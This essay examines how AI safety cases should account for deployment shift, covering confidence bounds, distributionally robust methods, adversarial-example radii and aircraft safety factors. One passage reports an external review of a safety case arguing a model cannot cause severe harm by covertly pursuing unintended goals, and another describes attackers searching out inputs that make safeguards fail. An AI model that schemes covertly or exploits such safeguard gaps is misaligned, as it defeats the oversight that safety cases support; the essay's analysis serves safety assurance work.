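# Who decides how much deployment shift an AI safety case must cover

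## What a safety case assumes about the conditions a system will meet

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. In the nuclear, rail and petrochemical industries, a company often needs a regulator to approve its safety case before it may build or operate a facility. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly shown that they followed set design rules, and critics objected that this did not push anyone to assess a system's overall safety. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have recently begun to write safety cases too.

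*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence consists of trustworthy facts, such as test results or field data. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

Assessors of the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in the United Kingdom worked with a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the plant needs the system to act. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), standard statistics would require between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands to give 99% confidence in that target. Anyone making this argument must also show, among other things, that the test demands resemble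 the real ones.

A full safety claim says that harmful failures will stay below a given rate in given conditions, with a given level of confidence. Published claims are often shorter. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Nobody can check this claim until someone specifies the conditions, the rate and the level of confidence.

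The conditions are the easiest part of a safety case to leave out, because they look like minor details. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of driverless cars' safety records, calls the specification of conditions "part of the claim itself". *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it moves among frail people, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot before they start work. A safety case for the factory is therefore of little use in the care home, even though the robot is the same.

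### How use departs from testing

Let P be the probability distribution of situations in the tests, and Q the distribution the system meets in use. Each situation is a pair: an input x and the right answer y. Deployment shift means that P(x, y) and Q(x, y) differ. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives essentially the same definition for distribution shift in general.

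The difference can arise because new kinds of input appear while the right answer to any given input stays the same. Liu and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. The classifier may miss a painted chair, even though the correct label is still "chair".

The right answers can also change while the inputs stay familiar. Suppose a shop's AI agent handles refund requests, and the shop shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30. Customers send the same emails as before, but some of the old answers are now wrong. This kind of shift is harder to notice because a monitor that checks only for unusual inputs will miss it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that familiar-looking inputs do not guarantee familiar conditions.

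Situations that were rare in testing can also become common in deployment. Strictly, this is a change in the distribution of inputs, like the paintings. It deserves separate treatment because the tests did include these situations, but too rarely to reveal much about them.

Shift is not harmful by definition. Users might start typing everything in capitals, which would be a large change by most statistical measures but do no damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that no general rule links an unspecified distance between distributions to the risk of catastrophe. The risk depends on whether the change affects the situations in which the system fails.

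Attackers look for situations in which a safeguard fails, so a safety case needs to handle adversarial pressure separately. Suppose one input in a billion makes a safeguard fail. Ordinary users will almost never type it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and post it online for others. If the developer blocks that input, the attacker looks for another. The distribution of inputs therefore depends on the safeguard and on how much effort people put into beating it, so there is no fixed distribution to estimate.

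The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a "minimax" rule, which is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that the rule wrongly treats Nature as an intelligent and malevolent opponent. He conceded that maximum caution is sometimes right, but he could not say when. A system that faces a real opponent seems a good candidate for such caution. People who want forbidden output from an AI model study its safeguards for weak points, which weather does not do to a flood wall.

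Planning for the worst case requires a limit on what it can include. *Assured autonomy* (2025), which applies operations research methods to AI systems, has planners stress-test against the least favourable distributions within a permitted set around the expected one. Someone has to choose the boundary of that set. For an attacker, the boundary is the level of skill, time, money and access the attacker is assumed to have.

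### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a company tests an AI agent on 10,000 requests drawn independently from P, and the agent handles all of them without a harmful failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.0003, or 0.03%. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, so the company can state with 95% confidence that the rate under P is below about 0.03%.

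If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper 95% limit on its probability is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for n above 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular disaster in their own operating theatre. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, note that it is very accurate when n is large and assumes independent trials.

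Suppose that requests to delete customer records make up one in 10,000 of the requests in P, and that the agent fails on all of them and no others. Its failure rate under P is 0.01%, well within the bound. The test set would contain one such request on average, but there is about a 37% chance that it would contain none and the agent would get a perfect score. If, after deployment, a large customer starts using the agent to clean up databases and deletion requests rise to 5% of the total, the failure rate also rises to 5%, which is 500 times the old rate, even though the agent hasn't changed.

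A more diligent tester might have counted the deletion requests separately. With only one such request in the test set, which the system handled correctly, the exact calculation rules out only failure rates above 95%.

So the 0.03% implies nothing about the failure rate under the deployment distribution Q until someone limits how far Q may lie from the test distribution P. One way is to assume that no situation is more than k times as common in use as it was in testing. The failure rate in use is then at most k times the rate under P, so with k = 10 the company can claim 0.3%. Another way is to assume that at least 99% of deployment requests still follow P and that the system fails on all the rest. The bound is then about 1.03%, nearly all of it from the assumed shift. Statisticians call the number that sets such a limit, here k or the 1%, the radius.

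The radius cannot be estimated from the 10,000 results, because all of them came from P, so information about Q has to come from elsewhere. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes one method for vehicles and other systems with declared operating conditions (their operational design domain). Engineers model how often each class of situation will occur, then re-weight existing test results to match. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo derive a confidence bound that still holds when the mix of demands in use differs from the mix in testing. Both methods help if someone knows the new mix, but re-weighting cannot help with a class of situation that has no test results.

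### Three decisions that people confuse

The example involves three separate choices: the size of the shift (k), the tolerated failure rate in use (r), and the required confidence. If α is the accepted chance of being wrong (5% for 95% confidence), the number of failure-free tests needed is about k × ln(1/α) / r.

| Allowed shift (k) | Tolerated failure rate in use | Confidence | Failure-free tests needed |
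|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0.1% | 95% | about 3,000 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0.1% | 99% | about 4,600 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 95% | about 30,000 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0.01% | 95% | about 30,000 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, while allowing for a tenfold shift takes ten times as many. A company that wants to look careful can therefore raise its confidence level with relatively few extra tests and make no allowance for shift. Its "99% confidence" will sound like a margin against surprises in the field, although it only guards against a lucky draw of tests from P.

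The last two rows give the same number of tests, which is probably why people treat the size of the shift and the tolerated rate as a single choice. The size of the shift is partly a prediction about the world, which can turn out wrong, while the tolerated rate expresses how much harm the decision-maker will accept.

Barrett and colleagues also use "confidence" to mean the degree of belief that the whole argument holds, as distinct from any probability stated inside the claim. They compare it to a forecaster's record of being right 95% of the time when predicting sun. In a fragment of a cyber-misuse safety case with seven components, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall. An assumption about k is one such component, and few people could honestly claim 99.3% confidence in it.

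### Whether the choices involve values

Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that choosing a threshold such as 95% involves an ethical judgment. He quotes a statistics textbook as saying that the usual significance levels became established "without any rigid theoretical justification". Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies one, so whoever accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter. For example, we demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

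Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability may be high enough to justify inoculating a pet monkey but not a child. If a scientist declares the batch "accepted", the standard used will be wrong for either the vet or the physician, and applying the strictest standard to everyone is wrong for the vet. Jeffrey thought the scientist should instead report the probability and let each of them decide.

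Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is p accepts the hypothesis that it is p, so the value judgment is still needed to accept that hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he ranked the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view.

The philosopher Heather Douglas gives Rudner's side a stronger argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argues that "inductive risk", the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, enters research well before anyone has a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who fed dioxin to rats. Pathologists read the same slides of female rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 seven experts, working at the paper industry's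 request, settled disputed slides by majority vote. Calling borderline cases harmless risks weak regulation and damage to public health, while calling them malignant risks needless cost to industry. Blinding could not fully remove the problem, because the livers of the heavily dosed rats showed visible signs of poisoning. The final probability already depends on these judgements, so whoever receives it cannot undo them.

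Jeffrey's division of labour works better in the AI agent's case than his critics allow, at least for two of the three decisions. The testers can report that the rate under P is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, below 0.046% with 99% and below 0.069% with 99.9%, and leave someone else to choose the confidence level and the tolerated rate.

Douglas's point still applies to the count of failures. If the agent deleted a file that the user probably did not want, a tester has to decide whether that was a failure. Counting it as one raises the 95% bound from 0.03% to about 0.047%. The testers can at least publish the borderline cases so that others can recount.

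Deployment shift poses a serious problem for Jeffrey's proposal. Testers can and should report the bound as a function of k. But a decision-maker who asks which k to expect is asking for a probability distribution over future uses, many of which nobody has thought of yet, and over how attackers will respond to the safeguards. Any single figure will reflect the forecaster's judgment about which mistake is worse. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele reaches a similar view about scientific advice in general. She grants that critics found real flaws in Rudner's argument, but concludes that advisers to policy makers cannot avoid value judgments in practice.

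Jeffrey's solution relies on the vet and the physician deciding separately, which creates a further difficulty for general-purpose AI. A developer that releases one model to everybody makes one decision for both low-stakes and high-stakes uses.

### Who could decide

Where records of real use exist and future use resembles them, data could help settle how much shift a safety case must cover. Engineers could also agree on a fixed margin and apply it without debating it each time, much as researchers apply the 5% significance level. Or a regulator could set the margin. Buhl and colleagues note that regulators typically set a safety case's objectives, meaning the requirements that define "safe enough", although developers sometimes choose their own. The people who would bear the harm clearly have a claim to a say, but somebody has to organise a way for them to have it.

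If none of these decides how much shift the safety case must cover, the developer does. Barrett and colleagues point out that car electronics and aircraft software have standards that match the rigour of assurance to the risk. They add that frontier AI had no such standards at the time, so its developers had to judge how much rigour was enough.

A developer may also decline to choose. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the document did not define severe harm or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant some teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society, not the company, should judge which harms count as severe. The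 reviewers replied that, without a social consensus, the company must at least state what scale of harm its case covers. To finish their review, they had to pick a threshold themselves: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

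## Estimating the size of a shift from data

Statisticians have tried to replace choices about deployment shift, such as the threshold DeepMind's reviewers picked, with estimates from data. Much of this work is in distributionally robust optimization, the study of how to make decisions that still work when the deployment distribution Q differs from the test distribution P.

Its methods start from an ambiguity set, meaning the set of distributions that a decision has to withstand. The usual set contains every Q within a distance ρ of P, so it is a ball around P with radius ρ. For a safety case, the guarantee is the worst failure rate in the ball:

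max Q(failure), over all Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ

D can be one of many measures of distance between P and Q. Total variation is the largest difference between an event's probability under P and its probability under Q. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(Q/P) over situations drawn from Q, and it grows when situations that were rare under P become common under Q.

"Robust" also has an older meaning in statistics, which is easy to confuse with this one. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two by timing. Classical robust statistics deals with errors and outliers that entered the data before the analysis, so the statistician optimistically looks for a cleaner distribution behind them. In distributionally robust methods, the changes come after the decision, so the analyst assumes the worst. A safety case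 needs the pessimistic kind, because a strange test result that a classical method would give little weight to as an outlier may be the failure that becomes common in use.

### What a given radius allows

Suppose a system fails in 0.1% of its tests, and ignore sampling error for now. With a total-variation radius of 0.01, at most one percentage point of probability can shift from successes to failures under Q, so the worst-case failure rate is 1.1%.

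The calculation for KL divergence looks harder, because the ball contains infinitely many distributions of every shape. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, show how to reduce such problems to a single yes-or-no event. The worst Q leaves the mix of situations among the failures as it was, does the same among the successes, and only raises the share of failures from p to q. The worst-case rate is the q above p that solves

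q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = ρ

| Measured failure rate | Total variation, ρ = 0.01 | KL, ρ = 0.01 | KL, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | about 0.8% | about 3.7% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | about 0.4% | about 2.3% |

The guarantee depends mostly on the radius ρ. Cutting the measured failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01% might take years of engineering, and demonstrating the improvement takes about ten times as many tests. This halves the KL bound and barely changes the total-variation bound. An analyst can improve the KL bound more than fourfold by changing the KL radius from 0.1 to 0.01, without changing the system.

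KL divergence can also understate the risk for systems that rarely fail. Blanchet and colleagues explain that an adversary limited by this kind of distance can only re-weight the samples the analyst already has. If a company centers the ball on its 10,000 failure-free results, no re-weighting can produce a failure, so the worst-case failure rate is 0% at every radius. The company would have to start instead from the 0.03% upper limit that the rule of three gives. A radius of 0.01 then allows a failure rate of about 0.5%.

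### Four ways to choose the radius

The easiest radius to justify covers only sampling error. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (Ma, Leung and colleagues, 2020) cites a rule based on the chi-squared distribution. For a large number N of pass-or-fail tests, the rule gives a KL radius of about 1.92/N at 95% confidence. With 10,000 tests, the radius is 0.00019, so if the measured failure rate is 0.1%, the true rate could be as high as about 0.17%. With a million tests, the radius is a hundred times smaller and the upper limit falls to about 0.106%.

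The radius shrinks because more tests estimate P more precisely. It does not measure how much the world will change. What customers ask for next month does not depend on whether the company ran ten thousand tests or a million. An analyst who uses this radius to protect against deployment shift will therefore have the least protection when the data set is largest. Blanchet and colleagues say that, for real shift, the radius may also depend on the decision-maker's attitude to risk, and that choosing it well is "not purely a statistical problem".

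To cover change in the world, an analyst could measure how far the data shifted between past years, or between hospitals, and choose a radius that includes 95% of those shifts. Cauchois and colleagues do something similar inside a single data set. Their models output a set of possible labels instead of one, and "coverage" is the share of cases in which the set includes the right label. The standard method, conformal prediction, adjusts a cut-off until the sets cover, say, 95% of a validation sample. This works only if future cases resemble that sample. By the equation above, the sets must cover about 97.5% of the validation sample to keep 95% coverage throughout a KL ball of radius 0.01.

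To find the radius, Cauchois and colleagues search the validation sample for its hardest parts. They pick random directions in the space of inputs and find the slice of data with the worst coverage along each one. In a test on synthetic data, they used 5,000 directions and required each slice to hold at least a third of the sample. They raised the cut-off until coverage held in the worst slice for 95% of the directions, and converted that cut-off into a radius. They reason that future data could easily shift as much as the existing data already vary.

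The method was tested on image collections that other researchers had rebuilt by carefully following the original procedure. The accuracy of published models had still fallen by 3 to 15% on the rebuilt CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and by more than 11% on the rebuilt ImageNet, a larger collection. Standard conformal prediction reached 88% coverage on the new CIFAR-10 against a target of 95%, and 80% on the new ImageNet against a target of 90%. In these tests, the robust versions consistently covered more, and their label sets were not much larger.

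In another, less encouraging experiment, they artificially shifted nine ordinary data sets and protected all of them with the same radius, 0.01, using a measure related to KL divergence. Average coverage rose above the target on five. The other four had larger shifts, and the paper names only one of them where coverage still held. The radius was roughly the median of the shifts the researchers had applied, which nobody knows before deployment.

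When the real shift exceeds the radius, the guarantee weakens gradually. If an analyst sets the cut-off for a KL radius of 0.01 and the true shift is 0.1, coverage can drop from 95% to about 88%. That drop may be tolerable for a system that suggests labels to a human. Cauchois and colleagues call their method for estimating the radius "well-motivated, but still heuristic", and say the right level of robustness is perhaps the most glaring open question.

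A more pragmatic approach is to tune the radius ρ until the guarantees hold often enough on held-out data. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, did this with records of power cuts from an electric utility in Indianapolis. The planner in their study has to buy resources before knowing how long the cuts will last. They fitted a forecasting model to data from 2014 to 2016. Each month from January 2017, they tuned ρ on the preceding 12 months of data to reach 90% coverage.

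Decisions based on an ordinary ball around the original model became more conservative over the years. The tuning was probably working as intended, since the ball must grow to include the truth as an old forecast becomes less accurate. Retraining the model helped, but the results were still sensitive to changes over time. Zhou and colleagues did better by using the model's recent errors to move the centre of the ball and change its shape, which kept costs lower and steadier for most of the period.

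Tuning the radius works well when conditions change slowly, but a sudden change does its damage before it appears in the last 12 months of data. The method also needs failures to learn from. An electric utility has plenty of power cuts every year, but a developer who wants to rule out a catastrophe lacks a comparable record of catastrophes to tune on. Somebody also has to choose the 90% target, since the same data could be used to tune for 99%.

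Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure the smallest shift that would overturn a finding and leave readers to judge whether a shift of that size is likely. If that shift has a KL divergence of d, the s-value is e^(−d). A value near 1 means that a tiny shift would overturn the finding, and a value of 0 means that no re-weighting of the data could.

Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets from 1973 that share almost the same regression line, illustrates this. The slope in each is 0.5 with a p-value of 0.00217, so the usual statistics don't distinguish them. The s-values for the slope are 0.465 and 0.63 in the first two sets, where a shift could reduce the slope to zero, and 0 in the other two, where no shift could.

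Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating an s-value above 0.6 as a warning. They base this on "our experience" and add that thresholds should generally depend on how much shift one expects. That caveat matters for rare failures. If a system has a measured failure rate of 0.1% and the company claims that the rate in use will stay below 1%, a KL shift of 0.014 is enough to break the claim. The s-value is therefore 0.986, well above the threshold. An s-value of 0.6 corresponds to a KL shift of 0.51, which would let the failure rate reach about 13%. To avoid the warning, the company could claim only that the rate will stay below about 13%, which few customers would find useful. The examples behind the threshold are mostly regression slopes and average effects, which don't behave like rare failures.

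Reporting the breaking point is the statistical version of Jeffrey's advice to report the evidence and let others decide. It is the most honest of the four approaches because it doesn't present a judgement as an estimate. But the people who receive the number have to know what it means. Ma and colleagues point out that a business manager can't tell what a KL radius of 0.01 means for sales or taxi demand. They translate it into a chance of loss, which a manager can judge. In an investment example, a radius of 0.01 has about the same effect as requiring that returns fall below −13% no more than 2% of the time. A safety case could likewise include a statement that the claim fails if deletion requests exceed 1% of traffic.

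### A radius fixed by custom

Researchers who study adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, have long used a radius that nobody estimates. A digital photograph stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. In the usual test on small photographs, the attacker may change each number by at most 8, which researchers write as 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. The allowed changes form a ball around each image instead of around a whole distribution, but the ball serves the same purpose, because the defence has to give the right answer everywhere inside it and may do anything outside.

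A shared limit lets researchers compare one defence with another, but its connection to real attackers is weak. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that papers on such defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" that correspond to no specific security concern. These papers usually assume that the attacker is given an image and can make only small changes to it, and Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether any real attacker would be in that position.

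Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past software that recognises the broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen. Viewers will notice, but they only want to see the fight. These changes alter many pixels by far more than 8/255, so a defence that is perfect within that limit might not stop them. Other attackers only need to avoid looking suspicious, and some can send any input they like. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers who study a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of an attacker bound by those rules.

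A very large radius may not be safer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested one in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using handwritten digits from MNIST. They examined a model with a proven radius of 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For 87% of the test images, a proof guaranteed that the model would still give the correct label if each pixel changed by up to 0.4.

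Tramèr and colleagues altered images within that limit, trying to turn each digit into a different one. Their automated method changed what people saw in 37% of cases, and altering the images by hand did so in 88%. The model's answer matched what people saw on only 60% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was still valid, because it guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same, even on images where that answer had become wrong.

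A radius of 0.4 is about thirteen times the customary limit for photographs, 8/255, and a ship altered by 8/255 still looks like a ship. If researchers respond to Gilmer's criticism by simply enlarging the radius, any single radius will still be too small for some images and too large for others, because some digits need much less alteration than others to become a different digit. In one case, altering 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

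A better measure of distance would solve this, but it would always have to place images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the original task, because anyone who had it could label a new image perfectly without the model by copying the label of the nearest known example.

### Objections and the statisticians' replies

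A shift's distance need not track the harm it causes, and the digit experiment is an extreme case. The AI agent's jump in deletion requests multiplied its failure rate by 500 but has a KL divergence of about 0.26. If one test request in 1,000 was typed in capitals and all users then switch to capitals, this harmless change has a KL divergence of about 6.9. The harmless shift is 26 times as large as the disastrous one, so a KL ball big enough to include the harmless shift allows almost anything.

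Statisticians reply that the ball can allow larger shifts in some directions than in others. Gupta and Rothenhäusler define a directional s-value, which lets the distribution of chosen variables change but keeps the distribution of everything else given those variables fixed. In the first of Anscombe's data sets, the s-value drops from 0.465 to 0 if only the horizontal variable may shift. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the space of situations into regions and give each its own limit. An analyst could then allow a large shift in deletion requests and a small one in routine questions. This is a good reply for dangers that somebody has already identified, but it does little for the company that never thought about deletion requests.

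Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, go further and restrict the distribution only in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Allowing harmless shifts therefore does not make the bound more pessimistic. But if the loss is simply the failure rate, their ambiguity set contains every distribution whose failure rate is below a confidence limit calculated from the sample, which gives the ordinary bound on the failure rate under P. Their guarantee assumes that the data come from the distribution the system will meet, so the method removes needless caution about sampling error but does not address deployment shift.

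A second complaint is overconservatism. Schuurmans and Patrinos note that anyone can get a valid guarantee by allowing every possible distribution, but doing so ignores all the data. When failures are rare, a much smaller set of distributions is enough to make the data irrelevant. Under a total-variation radius of 0.01, no company can support a claim that failures will stay below 1%, however good its system is, because a shift within that radius can add a full percentage point to the failure rate. Cauchois and colleagues add that models trained against worst-case shifts often seem to lose accuracy and may still fail under the shifts that occur naturally.

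Part of the problem is the shape of the ball. Zhou and colleagues argue that a badly shaped ball needs a large radius to reach the true distribution, and so includes many implausible ones. The number of variables also matters. For one popular distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn P into Q, Blanchet and colleagues report that the gap between a sample and its source shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), for n observations of d variables. With ten variables, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data. Their remedy is to require only that the ball contain some distribution that leads to the same decision as the true one, which permits a much smaller radius. Like the other refinements, it works best against sampling error.

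The hardest objection is that past shifts may not resemble future ones. When Cauchois and colleagues look for difficult slices of the validation sample, they hold the right answer to each input fixed, so their search can't reveal the effect of a change that makes correct answers wrong, such as a shop shortening its refund period. The final ball allows for some changes of that kind, but its size is estimated only from variation in the inputs. The slices also can't contain a type of request that is missing from the sample. Past data is even less informative when there are attackers. Gilmer and colleagues observe that samples of past attacks help a defender if the attacker has to commit to a method first, but help much less if the attacker can adapt to the finished model.

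The best reply is to use information about the future from outside the data set. Gupta and Rothenhäusler imagine a job programme that has run in New York and may open in Boston. If its estimated effect is sensitive to the age of the job seekers, Boston can find out the average age of its own job seekers and re-weight the New York results before it spends any money. Blanchet and colleagues describe a method for choosing investments that uses option prices, which reflect what traders expect. If traders expect a share to be volatile, the ambiguity set includes larger changes in its returns.

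Both replies depend on someone knowing where the system will be used. Boston has census data, and investors have market prices that reflect expectations each day. The developer of a general-purpose AI model has no comparable data on the people who will use it next year, and so must supply the forecast as well as the radius.

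## Fixed safety factors in aircraft and in AI company policies

A company that cannot estimate a radius from data can adopt a fixed margin instead, as aircraft engineers did in the 1930s. Engineers take the limit load, the greatest load they expect an aircraft to meet in service, and multiply it by a factor of safety. The structure must carry the result, called the ultimate load, without breaking. For airliners, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the factor at 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise. The eCFR, the online edition of the US regulations, sets the same factor for helicopters.

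If the strongest expected gust would load a wing with 100 tonnes, the wing must therefore hold 150. It must spring back into shape after any load up to 100 tonnes. Between 100 and 150 tonnes, it may bend permanently but must not fail.

### Where 1.5 came from

*Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history of US Air Force practice, quotes Wilbur Wright telling his father in 1900 that he was building a machine to hold about five times his weight. By the 1920s, American engineers believed, based on limited flight data, that their aircraft had a safety factor of about 2. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled up a fighter so sharply that it carried 7.8 times its weight. Its designers had allowed for 8.5, so the real margin was 9%. The Army raised the design figure for fighters to 12. By 1930 pilots had reached 9 times the aircraft's weight in one of the newer fighters, which implied a safety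 factor of 1.33.

The Air Corps, the Army's air arm, introduced a safety factor of 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tails. Muller and Schmid point out that the statistics could not justify either 1.5 or the alternative, 2. In flight tests, the loads on one fighter's tail came to about two-thirds of the loads its designers had assumed. One report took 2 as the proper factor and concluded that the design loads were too low, while a second assumed 1.5 and found that the same measurements supported it.

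Practical considerations led to the choice of 1.5. Aircraft were already flying at two-thirds of their design loads without breaking. F. R. Shanley, of the Civil Aeronautics Administration, preferred 1.5 because it allowed higher loads in flight than a factor of 2 and did not penalize existing aircraft. In 1934 the Air Corps extended the factor to the whole airframe, and the civil authorities adopted it too. A. Epstein, who drafted the Air Corps' structural specification, later called the factor's origin "an opinion of what was representative of service flight operations".

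The limit load was also a judgement. To cover the most violent manoeuvres on record, engineers would have needed to design fighters for 15.75 times their weight, including the safety factor. They thought the extra weight and lost performance were unwarranted, so they kept the load factors already in use. A pilot who repeated those manoeuvres would therefore use up part of the safety margin.

The Air Corps adopted a safety factor of 1.5 for tails before it began using the aluminium alloy that many engineers believe the number comes from. They believe 1.5 is simply the ratio of aluminium's breaking strength to the stress at which it starts to bend permanently, but Zipay, Modlin and Larsen show in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* that this ratio ranged from 1.25 to 1.85 in the materials of the time.

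### What the factor is meant to absorb

According to Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, standard accounts of structural mechanics expect a safety factor to compensate for five things:

- loads higher than anyone foresaw
- material weaker than anyone foresaw
- imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- failure mechanisms that nobody knows about
- human error, for example in the design

Zipay and colleagues, NASA structural engineers, reject much of this list. They say the aircraft factor covers loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They argue that it does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variable material or faulty manufacture, because engineers are supposed to control each of those separately. They call it "a serendipitous occurrence" if the spare strength saves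 an aircraft with misdrilled holes.

The disagreement matters because margin used up by one problem is not available for another. A wing built to hold 1.5 times its limit load survives a gust that loads it 30% over the limit. It also survives its limit load if its metal is 20% weaker than specified. If both happen together, the wing can hold only 1.2 times the limit load, and the gust breaks it.

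Aircraft sometimes exceed their design limits. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up over Gotemba, Japan, after turbulence loaded it far beyond its design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to 5g, before its crew levelled it out.

The margin adds less weight than one might expect. Zipay and colleagues estimate that lowering the safety factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would save 4% of an aircraft's structural weight, and lowering it to 1.25 would save 10.5%.

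### Whether probabilities should replace factors

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that no single value of the safety factor has any engineering significance, and that the probability of failure should replace it. A simple model from Zipay and colleagues supports the first claim. In this model, loads follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the limit load is n standard deviations from zero, and the structure breaks at exactly the ultimate load. With a safety factor of F, the chance that a given load breaks the structure is 1 − Φ(nF), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

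| Factor | Chance of failure, limit load at 2 standard deviations | Chance of failure, limit load at 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | about 1 in 160 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 1.4 | about 1 in 390 | about 1 in 75,000 |
| 1.5 | about 1 in 740 | about 1 in 290,000 |

A factor of 1.5 is about 400 times safer in the last column than in the middle one, so the factor means little until someone specifies how rare the limit load is.

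Building codes base their safety factors partly on probabilities. Larsen and Raju's *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach* explains that code writers choose a failure probability and derive a separate factor for each kind of load and strength. One standard US combination multiplies a building's own weight by 1.2 and the load on its floors by 1.6, because floor loads are harder to predict. For a steel member in tension, engineers count only 90% of the calculated strength against permanent stretching and 75% against rupture.

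Suppose such a member supports 150 tonnes of building and 50 tonnes of floor load. It needs a strength against stretching of (1.2 × 150 + 1.6 × 50) / 0.9, or about 289 tonnes, which is 1.44 times the actual load. If the two loads are swapped, the overall factor rises to 1.67. The Eurocodes, the common European standards for load-bearing structures, also use separate factors. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen call the basis for these factors "semi-probabilistic" in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*.

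The code writers still took their target level of safety from past practice, not from statistics. According to Larsen and Raju, they calibrated the factors so that new structures would be about as reliable as older ones, but with less variation.

Hansson doubts that probabilities can completely replace safety factors. Test data often don't show which type of distribution a quantity follows, and the choice matters most for extreme values. For example, when a lognormal and a gamma distribution of loads have the same average and a standard deviation of 20% of that average, they give similar chances of a load above 1.5 times the average, about 1.6% and 1.3% respectively. For a load above twice the average, the chances differ more than fourfold, at about 16 and 3.5 in 100,000.

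A calculation also cannot correct for the possibility that it is wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should keep the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be mistaken. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Engineers can use probabilities to set priorities and compare safety measures, and safety factors to deal with dangers that have no meaningful probability.

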